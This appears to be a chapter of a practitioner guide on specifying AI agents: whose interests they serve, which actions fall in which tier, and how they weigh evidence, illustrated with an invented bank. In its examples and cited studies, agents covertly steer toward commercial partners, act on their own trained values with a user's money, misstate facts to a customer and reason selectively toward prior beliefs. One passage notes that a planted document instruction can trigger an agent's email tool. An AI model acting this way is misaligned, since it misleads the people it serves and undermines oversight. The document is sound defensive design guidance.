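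The deployer's own targets are the easiest influence to overlook, because the people who set them do not regard them as outside interests. Suppose a bank's management instructs its agent to "avoid raising unnecessary queries", and the officer who reads the agent's memo does not see that instruction. Management may have written it to save time, but an agent that follows it could leave out doubts that would have lost the bank a client. The sales department would then be a hidden principal within the bank.

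### Loyalty and disclosure in agency law

The law has dealt with divided loyalties for centuries, in the rules on people who act for others. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. A human agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. In particular, the agent may not:

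1. take a material benefit from transactions made for the principal;
2. support an adverse party in such a transaction;
3. compete with the principal or help its competitors;
4. use the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes or someone else's.

The agent must also make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts the principal would want to know, and has the burden of showing that it disclosed enough. Nobody can write instructions for every situation, so a general duty of loyalty covers the rest. For example, an employer with a loyal purchasing agent doesn't have to forbid each kind of kickback.

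Each rule suggests a question about an AI agent. Does anyone earn a commission when it picks a supplier? Does the developer also serve the other side of the deal, or sell a competing service? Does the developer train new models on the deployer's files? Kolt points out that a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal consents or an emergency makes it impossible to ask, whereas an AI agent may routinely call on other agents. It is unclear whether those agents should report conflicts of interest to the agent that called them or to that agent's principal.

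The rules do not fully apply to AI agents. Disclosure depends on what an agent knows, and researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows". Penalties and profit shares work on people because people care about money. Kolt also argues that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence rather than disloyalty. To tell the two apart, a deployer needs to check whom the errors favour as well as count them. Ordinary mistakes should affect different suppliers or clients more or less at random, whereas steering favours one party.

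Agency law also covers third parties. Riedl and Desai explain that when a human agent reveals whom they act for, the contract is between the principal and the third party, who can judge whether that principal can pay. If the agent conceals that they have a principal, the third party can hold the agent to the contract. Computer scientists usually consider only the agent and its user, so training a model to be honest does not necessarily teach it to tell outsiders whom it represents. Riedl and Desai give the example of a bot that reserves restaurant tables for resale, which leaves the restaurant with an empty table and nobody to charge.

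Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks a category for developers, who design, build and market an agent and continue to shape what it does while it purportedly acts for the user. Lee calls them "shadow principals" and describes their influence as persistent (it lasts from one task to the next), extensive (it affects many of the agent's actions), obscured (the user cannot see it) and incomplete (it does not control any particular result). This places developers between ordinary principals, who give instructions openly, and outsiders. Lee concludes that agency law has no adequate tools for dealing with shadow principals, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

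In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose that the US Congress place a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers of consumer agents, starting in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare. These companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue sharing, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user. They would need the user's informed consent to use data from the agent's work for anything beyond the user's task, and the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. The duty has to fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets. It also has to come from legislation or regulation, because courts are unlikely to find an agency relationship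 where the user does not directly control the developer.

The brief's main argument against relying on disclosure is convincing. A notice helps only people who have time to read it and an alternative to switch to, and users may never see the options an agent rejected. The brief is less precise when it says that no rules currently require disclosure of these conflicts. It acknowledges elsewhere that US endorsement guidelines, which call for disclosure of connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility, should in theory apply to agents. Part of the problem may therefore be enforcement.

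Loyalty to the user also doesn't protect affected parties. If the invented bank's agent were perfectly loyal to the bank, it would owe the client no more than the bank does, and the proposed duty would not help a namesake. Their protection has to come from other law, such as data protection rules, and from what the deployer writes into the agent's specification.

### When outside influence is legitimate

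Few people would call a developer disloyal for preventing its model from helping with fraud, or an employer disloyal for limiting its assistant to company business, though both restrict what the user can do. A deployer may even choose a developer for its safety limits, and agency law never obliged an agent to break the law for a principal. The strict view that an agent should serve only the user would also rule out a shop's assistant that recommends the shop's own goods. Riedl and Desai discuss an example from the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the example, a seller's assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to talk about the seller's own. That is acceptable from a seller's assistant, but the same instruction in an agent that a platform offers to help people shop would work against the user, who believes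 the agent is on their side.

An agent's influence is acceptable, rather than concealed steering, if the principal knows about it or could easily find out, if it is consistent with the role in which the agent presents itself, and if it leaves the principal able to go elsewhere, as an open refusal does but a doctored ranking does not. Good motives do not make concealed steering acceptable. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that pays more for a record player because the seller has promised to oppose animal cruelty, a value the agent acquired in training. By choosing silently, the agent spends the user's money on someone else's values. It could instead present both prices and mention the promise, so that the user could decide whether the promise was worth the difference.

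Some rules cannot be public. If a bank published exactly what triggers a closer check, money launderers would adapt, and many countries forbid banks from telling clients about suspicion reports filed on them. Disclosure must therefore reach the principal and those who supervise it, but it need not always reach everyone the agent deals with. A useful test is whether the person who relies on the output would make a different decision after reading the agent's full instructions and its suppliers' contracts.

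### Checks a deployer can run

The most direct check is to swap names. The team copies real files, changes only one name in each copy (a supplier, a data source, or the model's developer), and compares the agent's results for the originals and the copies. It should also shuffle the order of options, in case the agent favours whichever comes first, and run some files twice unchanged to see how much the output varies on its own.

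Small tests give weak evidence. Suppose that in 100 pairs of files, the agent favours the deployer's commercial partner in 12 pairs and the rival in four, and treats them alike in the rest. If the name had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the team should run more pairs before drawing a conclusion. Even if none of the 100 pairs shows a difference, the true rate of differences could be as high as 3%.

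The choice of files also affects the result. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models almost always chose familiar brands when the products were otherwise identical, but that their dominance disappeared when quality differed at all. Identical files therefore help expose a preference but exaggerate how often it would change a real decision. A team should then test pairs in which the less familiar option is slightly better, because a preference that persists despite a real difference in quality does more damage.

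Grading errors can also hide the bias. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the grading model's output limit was too low, so it ran out of space and returned no verdict. The sponsored rate was measured at 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% they expected. Someone should read a sample of the graded answers before trusting a reassuring result.

Running the same files through models from different developers can reveal a preference that only one model has. It will miss a preference that all the models share, and Khan and colleagues found that source preferences were strongly correlated across models. Comparing the models' results with those of experienced staff or a simple written rule can reveal some of these shared preferences.

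Tests cannot detect an arrangement that has not yet affected any result, so someone also has to check the contracts for referral fees, affiliate payments, rebates, revenue sharing, rights to reuse data, and clauses that let a supplier change rankings or default settings without notice. Tool operators often insert advertisements themselves, so the deployer has to ask each operator about them, as well as the company that sold it the agent.

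The findings go into a conflict register. For each conflict, it lists who has the interest, through which layer it could reach the agent, how it could change the output, what the deployer has done about it, who is responsible and when they will next review it. A new model, supplier or bonus scheme should also trigger a review. The register should include the deployer's own targets, and someone outside the department that benefits should keep it.

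Finally, the deployer should write an ordered list of whose interests prevail when principals disagree. The team can test whether the agent follows the list by building files in which two interests conflict and checking which one it favors. No one can test an instruction like "Balance the interests of all parties" because it doesn't specify which interest should prevail.

### The invented bank's entries

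The bank wants more clients, and it has a legal duty to find out where their money came from. Naming "the bank" as principal therefore does not specify which aim the agent serves. The bank makes this clear by giving the compliance department sole control of the agent's instructions and keeping commercial information out of the files. The agent does not need to know a client's expected fees, for example, because they have no bearing on where the money came from.

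| Checklist line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The bank, represented for this agent by the head of compliance. The client is an affected party, not a principal. |
| People who never use the agent | Relatives, business partners, namesakes and victims of financial crime. The data protection officer is responsible for the interests of those named in files or confused with someone who is. |
| Article 27 | Does not apply. The bank will reassess before it uses any memo in a decision about lending to an individual. |
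| Priority order | 1. The law. 2. A complete and accurate account for the officer. 3. Fair and prompt treatment of the client. Growth targets have no place in the agent's instructions. If the model's safety limits stop it from completing a step, the memo states this. |
| Conflict: winning clients | Relationship managers earn bonuses for new clients and choose the documents. Compliance sets a minimum list of documents, and managers cannot edit the memo. |
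| Conflict: registry supplier | The company that resells registry data also sells "enhanced" reports and could promote them in its results. The contract forbids paid placement, and the agent queries official registries directly where it can. |
| Conflict: model developer | Some clients' fortunes come from shares in AI companies, including the developer. These files are part of the swap test. |
| Swap test | 200 closed files before release and after any change of model or supplier. In each pair, one copy differs only in a company's name, the expected fees or the name of the firm that introduced the client. An officer reviews every pair in which the unexplained items differ. |

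The bank removes the fees from live files, but they stay in the swap test because a relationship manager may mention them in an uploaded email.

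## Setting which actions and decisions are the agent's

Once a team has named the agent's principal, it can decide what the agent may do on that principal's behalf. An agent's decision scope specifies which decisions it may make, which it may only advise on, and which it must not be involved in. Arora and colleagues use the term "under-specified agency" for agents whose teams leave this scope implicit.

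### The Agentic Delegation Policy

Arora and colleagues propose that a team write an Agentic Delegation Policy once the Agency Justification Record has shown that the job needs an agent. They chose the word "policy" over "contract" because a requirements document cannot enforce mutual obligations, and accountability stays with the organisation. The policy has six parts, shown here with their entries for the hospital discharge agent:

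| Part | What it specifies | Discharge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, what counts as success or failure, and when to stop | Succeeds when every medication discrepancy is resolved or escalated and a clinician has signed off. Stops if chart data is still missing after two hours, a system is unavailable or a clinician overrides it |
| Authority | What the agent may do, in three tiers | Alone: read the chart, compare medication lists, retrieve schedules. With approval: flag discrepancies, draft discharge instructions. Never: sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |
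| Information and memory | Trusted sources, which source prevails, what the agent may keep and for how long | Deletes the patient's details when the episode of care closes; may keep anonymised patterns |
| Coordination | When the agent must ask, hand over or escalate | Sends unresolved conflicts between its component agents to a clinician after a set number of attempts |
| Assurance | Checks, attack tests and logs, all stated before deployment | Logs every access to data; testers try malicious discharge notes |
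| Evolution | How the policy stays valid when the system changes | A new model must pass tests of every tier boundary and escalation rule |

In the autonomous tier, the agent acts without review. Arora and colleagues reserve this tier for actions such as reading data and running calculations that take little compute. In the advisory tier, the agent may propose an action but needs a person's approval before carrying it out. The agent must never take actions in the prohibited tier, whatever its instructions, because those instructions may come from a careless user or a malicious document. The policy should be as long as the risk warrants, so an internal coding tool might need only basic limits.

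In the example, the agent compares medication lists on its own because the comparison doesn't change a record. But if the agent misses a discrepancy, the clinician receives a draft that doesn't flag it. Sorting actions by whether they change a record has therefore put one of the most dangerous steps in the autonomous tier, which has the least oversight. The clinician can catch this error before signing only by comparing the lists too.

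### Stop conditions

A stop condition is a circumstance in which the agent must give up and return control to a person. Arora and colleagues recommend limits on attempts, time and uncertainty. They argue that letting an agent "keep trying" is a requirements decision, and that agents often run out of control because nobody made that decision. A limit on attempts can protect accuracy as well as the budget. Without one, an agent that cannot find a company in a registry may try other spellings until it finds a different company with a similar name.

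Software can easily count attempts and hours, but the team has to set the limits. The discharge policy has the agent escalate after "N attempts", and software can't enforce that limit until someone replaces N with a number.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, which occurs at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced, from escalation, which the agent starts when it judges that it should not continue. Escalation fails when the agent is confidently wrong. A team can reduce this problem by basing escalation on conditions that ordinary code can test, such as whether the registry gives a different date of birth. A condition such as "the agent is less than 80% sure" still depends on the model's estimate of its own confidence.

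Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. In the original design, an expert approved every email. As accuracy improved, the designers dropped that checkpoint and sent only low-confidence items to the expert. The paper gives no error rates, but the change was reasonable because someone who receives the wrong document can notice and forward it. Nobody is in a similar position to notice when a memo on a client's wealth leaves out a company.

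Stopping also takes staff time. Suppose the agent stops early on 100 of the invented bank's 1,000 monthly files, and an officer then needs 90 minutes for each. Those files take 150 of the 480 hours, which leaves 22 minutes for each of the other 900. Looser limits would free some of that time, but more memos would contain guesses.

### Operating envelopes and levels of independence

Cuneo and colleagues use an Agent Operating Envelope for a similar purpose. It lists permitted actions, prohibited actions and required approvals, along with the accounts, data, tools and counterparties they apply to. It also limits the agent's resources and the length of its mandate, and states when the agent must escalate and when the organisation will revoke its authority. The team has to assess the envelope as a whole, because actions that are harmless separately can do damage together. In their fictional bank,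 for example, an agent investing a client's money must not use up the cash set aside for a bill the client has approved.

They summarise the envelope with a level from 0 to 4. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a different scale, from 1 to 5, based on the user's role. Both scales run from least to most independent, but levels in the same row are not equivalent:

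| Cuneo and colleagues: what the agent is authorised to do | Feng and colleagues: what the user does |
|---|---|
| 0. Assist: presents information without recommending a course of action | 1. Operator: directs the work, with the agent helping on request |
| 1. Recommend: advises, while a person decides and acts | 2. Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent |
| 2. Act with approval: needs a person's approval for each consequential external action | 3. Consultant: gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads |
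| 3. Bounded autonomous: takes a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval | 4. Approver: steps in only when the agent is blocked or needs consent |
| 4. High-authority autonomous: coordinates broader tasks under supervision | 5. Observer: can watch the agent or shut it down, and nothing else |

The same agent can rank very differently on the two scales. An agent that reads thousands of documents alone and then presents a summary is at level 0 on the first scale and could be at level 5 on the second. The tiers of Arora and colleagues classify individual actions, so the reading would fall in the autonomous tier, and the agent as a whole would have no level. These tiers also cover actions that the agent must never take, which a scale of user roles does not.

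Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from what the agent is capable of. They describe one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same request for research on the economic impact of generative AI at each of five levels of autonomy. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report. However, their proposed test for finding an agent's level undercuts this distinction, because it measures how much autonomy the agent can handle. Testers first run the agent without a user, then add user involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. A deployer instead needs a record of how much autonomy it has granted the agent.

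The frameworks also disagree about whether a level indicates risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the user-role scale and ties higher levels to stricter governance. Cuneo and colleagues say that their levels do not measure risk, and they do not prescribe standard tests for each level. Their position is more convincing. Feng and colleagues themselves describe an agent that is highly autonomous but can do little, because it runs calculations unsupervised and can use only a calculator. They also point out that requiring approval may make little difference. An agent that needs one simple click from a user to earn money poses much the same risk as one that needs no click.

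Safin and Balta keep autonomy and reach on separate scales. The reach scale runs from an agent that works only on the text it receives to one that makes final changes to official records. They link the two scales because an agent's actions should be more limited when people have fewer chances to correct its errors. A large organisation may still want a single number to sort many agents. In a case study published by IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD uses five levels that take account of permissions and data as well as human oversight, and reviews agents at higher levels more closely. But the level should only summarise the operating envelope, which should determine what the agent may do.

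### Assigning actions to tiers

One agent usually needs several tiers. Subbarayalu's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* gives the example of a customer service agent that may read a record, draft a reply and propose a payment, but may not delete data. The team should therefore start by listing every action the agent's tools allow, including those nobody intends it to take.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation, did this for its own IT support agent. Dayos scored each type of support ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. The scores put the tickets in three tiers:

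| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60%: low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user confirms. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30%: moderate severity, partly reversible | Failed connections between systems, updates to the list of accounts | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
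| 10%: high severity, hard to reverse | Releases of new software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study is a useful example of the method, but it gives no error rate, so it is poor evidence that these tiers are safe.

The question about reversibility should cover an action's consequences as well as the action. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can lock the account again but cannot recover whatever the impostor copied. Errors in the first tier can therefore do lasting damage, although the case study says they cannot because every action in that tier is reversible. Requiring approval does not solve this problem because, as Safin and Balta note, reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorises it.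 They recommend making some actions easier to undo by having the agent write to a draft or pending record, which becomes official only when someone releases it.

The question about review also needs care, and the case study does not explain how Dayos combined its three scores. A lack of reviewers is a good reason to automate an action and audit a sample if errors would be mild and easy to undo, but if errors would be severe, it is a reason to prohibit the action or reduce its volume until people can keep up.

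The Dayos agent itself reads each ticket and judges its urgency and complexity. If it mistook a security change for a routine access request, it could give itself more authority than Dayos intended. To prevent this, a deployer can attach the tier to the tool, so that a call to change security settings fails no matter how the agent classified the ticket.

### Identity and permissions

The tiers only work if the agent's permissions match them. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. For example, IMDA notes that a coding assistant may not need to search the web if it already has the latest software documentation.

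IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically. A central register should link this identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If an agent uses an employee's login, nobody can tell which of them opened a file, and the organisation cannot block one without blocking the other. A register also helps the organisation find agents it no longer needs. Subbarayalu describes a marketing agent that still had access to live customer data three months after its campaign ended.

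A person who authorises an agent should not be able to give it permissions that they do not have. Without this rule, a junior employee could use an agent to fetch files they are not allowed to open. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent should usually have far fewer permissions than the person. The permissions should also expire, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. If an agent starts other agents to do part of its work, Subbarayalu recommends that none of them have more authority than the agent that started them.

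IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions. A deployer can often avoid this problem by starting a separate run for each case, with credentials that cover only that case.

### Why limits belong in software

IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits in prompts, which an agent may "forget" or an attacker may bypass. For example, an agent told in its prompt to "never email the client" would probably comply, but a hidden instruction in a client's document might still cause it to use its email tool. Removing the tool would prevent this.

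If the agent needs a tool for some purposes, the team can restrict the tool without removing it. Safin and Balta call this tool fencing. A search tool might accept queries to only one database, or a form might reject entries in fields reserved for people. The tool enforces the limit, so it holds whatever the model outputs.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in another of IMDA's case studies, does this for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each month's run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent can use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, so nobody can trick the agent into revealing them. In Cuneo and colleagues' fictional bank, the client approves a payment for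 a specific payee, amount, currency and date, and must approve it again if any of these changes.

Such limits work for anything a team can define exactly, such as a maximum payment, but no simple rule can identify a misleading summary. IMDA accepts that a second model may be the better safeguard where fixed rules cannot capture the risk, and recommends more monitoring or human review where limits are less reliable.

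### How advice can settle a decision

The hypothetical bank's agent can affect a decision by leaving a company out of a memo, but an adviser can also strongly influence a decision without omitting anything. A recommendation gives the reader a default that takes effort to reject, and a ranking determines which options a busy reader examines.

The way an agent asks a question can have a similar effect. In the research example from Feng and colleagues, the level 3 agent asks the user what the report should be like. The level 4 agent chooses a format itself and asks the user to confirm it. The user has the final say in both cases, but the level 4 agent has already made most of the decision.

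Statements to outsiders need their own tier for the same reason. Subbarayalu describes an AI insurance agent that confirmed in writing that a customer's policy included a benefit it did not have. The company took three weeks to find the error. The agent was allowed to read and summarise product information, but nobody had decided what it could promise. Checking only which records the agent could change would have missed this risk.

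Bank of Singapore's source-of-wealth agent, described earlier, shows how a bank can limit an agent that advises on decisions. According to IMDA, its component agents perform narrow tasks, start only when a set workflow triggers them and have no authority to decide. People review the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and again at the end. The earlier review is especially useful because it can catch a misread figure before the agents rely on it in the draft. Calling the output advisory does less to limit the agent's influence, because it establishes who is responsible for the decision but not how often that person departs from the draft.

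### The SCHUFA ruling

How European data protection law applies to a decision also depends on more than who formally makes it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case.

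A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete some entries she said were wrong. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that producing the score is an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract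 with the person.

The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the agency would not have to explain how it reached the score, and the lender could not explain it because it would not know. Under the court's reading, such scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the scoring relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

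The ruling does not make all influential advice an automated decision. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, the conclusion depends on the German court's finding about how closely banks follow the score. SCHUFA also produced a number for other companies, while the invented bank's agent writes a memo for the bank's own staff. The bank has access to the memo's sources, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. But if officers refuse nearly every client whose memo reports unexplained wealth, the bank will struggle to argue that the memo is only background reading.

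Penalties for breaking these rules can be large. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber had deactivated accounts automatically without adequately informing the drivers, and that it would appeal. The Hamburg regulator imposed a smaller fine of €492,000 on a company that rejected people by algorithm and then failed to explain why, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025). Neither case establishes how much a person must contribute before a decision stops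 being automated.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, a change the digital rights group EDRi (2026) opposed. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had dropped the change by March 2026. A deployer should check the current text before relying on either version.

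The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation (2024), which applies from July 2027, has a more specific rule for banks. When a bank uses automated or AI systems, any decision to accept or refuse a client requires "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. A bank therefore cannot put these decisions in the autonomous tier.

### What to record about each downstream decision

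The checklist needs a separate entry for each decision that the agent's output feeds into, including decisions in other departments. Each entry should cover:

- who makes the decision, and whether they have the time, information and authority to depart from the output;
- what the agent contributes (facts, a ranking, a score or a recommendation) and which omissions would change the outcome;
- what the decision-maker sees apart from the agent's output;
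- what the decision does to the affected party, and how that person can get an explanation or contest it;
- how often an unfavourable output leads to an unfavourable decision.

The overall rate of agreement is a poor substitute for the last item. Suppose 60 of the bank's 1,000 memos report unexplained wealth. Officers refuse 40 of those clients and accept the other 20, along with everyone else. They have overruled a third of the unfavourable memos, but their 98% agreement rate across all files could be mistaken for blind trust. If they had refused 59 of the 60, the memo would be close to deciding the outcome. High agreement could also mean the memos are good, so the bank needs to find out whether officers reach the same conclusions from the original documents.

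### The invented bank's entries

The bank does not let the agent recommend acceptance or refusal, because the officer can decide without a recommendation and would find it hard to ignore one. This puts the agent at level 0 on Cuneo and colleagues' scale. It is at level 4 on the user-role scale because it works alone until it finishes, needs an approval or has to stop. The numbers in the table are invented, and the bank will adjust them after testing.

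| Checklist line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Acts alone | Reads the documents in the assigned file, searches approved registries, compares the results and saves a draft memo in a separate folder. |
| Proposes | Requests to the client for missing documents, and purchases of paid registry reports. An officer approves each one and sends or orders it. |
| Never | Accepts, refuses or scores a client, or recommends any of these outcomes. Contacts anyone outside compliance, changes client records, opens another client's file or searches the open web. |
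| Limits for each search | After three failed attempts, the agent lists the search as unresolved and continues with the rest of the file. |
| Stop conditions for the file | Four hours of work or 200 registry queries; a required document that is missing or unreadable; two people in a registry who both match the client, with nothing in the documents to tell them apart; an officer's order. The officer receives the unfinished memo with the reason at the top. |
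| Identity and permissions | The agent has its own identity, registered to the head of compliance. For each file it gets new credentials, which expire when it finishes or stops. They let it read only what the assigned officer may see and write only to the draft folder. |
| Enforcement | The tools and credentials enforce the limits on access, contact, queries and time. Software cannot reliably detect every implied recommendation, so officers report any they find. |
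| Downstream decision | Accepting or refusing the client. The assigned officer decides, with the original documents and registry entries available beside the memo, and writes the reasons. |
| Reliance on the memo | Each month, compliance calculates how often a memo that reports unexplained wealth leads to a refusal. Until the bank has evidence that officers judge these files independently, it gives refused clients the safeguards of Article 22, within the limits of the law on suspicion reports. |
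| Other uses | None. A department that wants to use the memos for another decision needs a new entry first. |

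## Specifying how the agent gathers and weighs evidence

An agent can stay within its permitted actions and still reach an unsound conclusion, because it chooses where to look, which results to use and when to stop. Suppose a client of the invented bank says $12 million came from selling a company in 2016. The agent has to turn that claim into questions, search for answers, select results, compare them, reach a conclusion and report how well the evidence supports it. The team can write rules for each step.

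### The question and the search

An instruction like "Confirm that the client sold the company" encourages the agent to stop at the first document that agrees. An open question like "Who owned the company from 2010 to 2016, who bought it and what did they pay?" can produce an answer that contradicts the client. The agent must also be allowed to answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question, since a form that accepts only yes or no forces the agent to guess when evidence is missing.

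The rules should list the allowed sources and specify which one prevails when they disagree. This ranking should vary with the type of fact. A company registry is a good source for who owned shares and when, but it may not record the price, for which the sale contract and a bank statement are better. The memo should present the higher-ranked source's version first but still show the other, because official sources contain errors too.

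The rules also need to define independence, so that documents with the same origin count as one source. A sale contract, a tax return and a letter from the client's accountant may all repeat a figure that the client supplied. Even a registry entry may only record what the client's own company filed.

A duty to look for contrary evidence is too vague to test unless the team names the searches. For the 2016 sale, the agent could check whether the registry lists another owner, whether the company was insolvent before the sale, and whether anyone sued over it. These searches take time and can cast suspicion on honest clients, so the bank should require them only for wealth that matters to the decision. The agent should also look for evidence that favors the client. If the dates conflict, it should check for an innocent explanation, such as a delay between signing and registration.

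The previous section's limits on attempts and hours set when the agent must give up. A stopping rule also needs to set the minimum work the agent must finish before it may report that it found nothing or that everything agrees. Without a minimum, an agent can stop early when the result supports a conclusion it favors and keep searching otherwise.

An agent may also fill a gap in its evidence with the wrong information. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of three open-weight models working with files and databases. Two of the four recurring failures were replacing a missing item with a plausible alternative and letting irrelevant data distort the answer. Roig works for a company that sells AI software, and the models are now old, so the study is more useful as a list of failures to test for than as a measure of how often they happen. The bank's agent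 should treat a company with a similar name as a different company until a registration number, address or director links the two.

### Expired documents at Cyber Sierra

A search can return an authentic document that is no longer valid. IMDA describes this problem at Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent answers security and compliance questionnaires by searching policies, certificates and past answers. During early development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when the files held several versions of a document, some of them expired, or when it copied from an old questionnaire whose source documents had since expired.

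Cyber Sierra linked documents, policies and certifications in a graph and labelled them with details such as version, expiry date, location and topic. Ordinary software then used those labels to ensure that the agent received only relevant, current documents. The team therefore didn't have to rely on the model to detect an expiry date in the middle of a long file or follow a prompt instruction to use only current documents.

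The agent's other safeguards might not have solved the problem, because an answer based on an expired certificate can still match the retrieved evidence. A language model checks whether each answer addresses the question, matches that evidence and avoids invented claims, and automatic scores measure similar qualities. The run ends if the answer fails either check three times.

The case study gives no error rates, and the fix depends on correct labels. The fix also needs adapting for work on past events. A certificate of current ownership goes out of date quickly, but a 2016 sale contract is the best evidence of a 2016 sale, and a filter that removed old documents would delete it. The bank should therefore require recent evidence for claims about the present, and evidence from about the time of the event for claims about the past.

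### Conclusions that follow prior beliefs

An agent's conclusion can depend on the model's prior beliefs, even when the evidence is identical. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave agents invented datasets in three fields. Within each field, only the labels on the numbers changed.

| Task | Data | Labels, from least to most believable for the models | Correct answer |
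|---|---|---|---|
| Does an exposure cause throat (pharyngeal) cancer? | 20,000 health records | COVID-19 vaccination, "exposure X", alcohol | Yes |
| Did fraud shift the margin between two candidates by more than 0.5 percentage points? | About 12,000 to 16,000 polling units | United States, "country X", Venezuela | Yes, by about 0.9 points |
| Is an attacker more likely than not to win decisively in 2028? | 843 historical cases, expert assessments and simulations | China against Taiwan, "state A" against "state B", Turkey against Cyprus | Yes, with probability 0.58 |

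Yang measured the models' beliefs separately, before they saw any data. Each model compared the three claims in a field two at a time and picked the likelier one. Three pairs, two orders, nine wordings of the question and three phrasings of the claims gave 162 comparisons per field. A standard statistical model, Bradley–Terry, turned the choices into a strength θ for each claim, where the probability of choosing claim j over claim k is e^θj / (e^θj + e^θk). When two claims differ by 2 in strength, a model chooses the stronger one about 88% of the time. The ordering in the table held for all four models, except that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the unnamed states' conflict lowest.

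The four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then analysed the data, writing their own code and choosing their own methods. Each model analysed ten versions of the data under each label, five times per version, for 1,800 runs in total. In all three fields, the models answered yes most often under the label they found most believable and least often under the one they found least believable. The differences could be very large. GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure caused cancer in 100% of runs when the label was alcohol and in 12% when it was vaccination.

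The medical task shows how this happened. The correct analysis adjusts for differences between people that existed before the exposure, such as age and earlier illness. The data also included doctor's visits and medication during follow-up. Adjusting for these is a mistake because people made ill by the exposure visit the doctor more, so comparing only people with similar numbers of later visits hides part of the harm. Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless but the same mistake made it look harmful. The table shows how often each model used the mistaken adjustment for its final answer.

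| Model | Harmful exposure (mistake hides harm): alcohol / vaccination | Harmless exposure (mistake invents harm): alcohol / vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 made the mistake more often whenever it led towards what they already believed. A belief that later doctor's visits matter more for vaccines than for alcohol would not explain this, because it would have made the mistake more common for vaccines in both datasets. The models also searched longer when the data contradicted their beliefs. After first running the correct analysis of the harmful exposure, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 1.08 further commands if the label was alcohol and 4.48 if it was vaccination. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated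 reasoning, meaning a selective search for or use of evidence that favours a preferred conclusion. The evidence was weaker in the election and conflict tasks.

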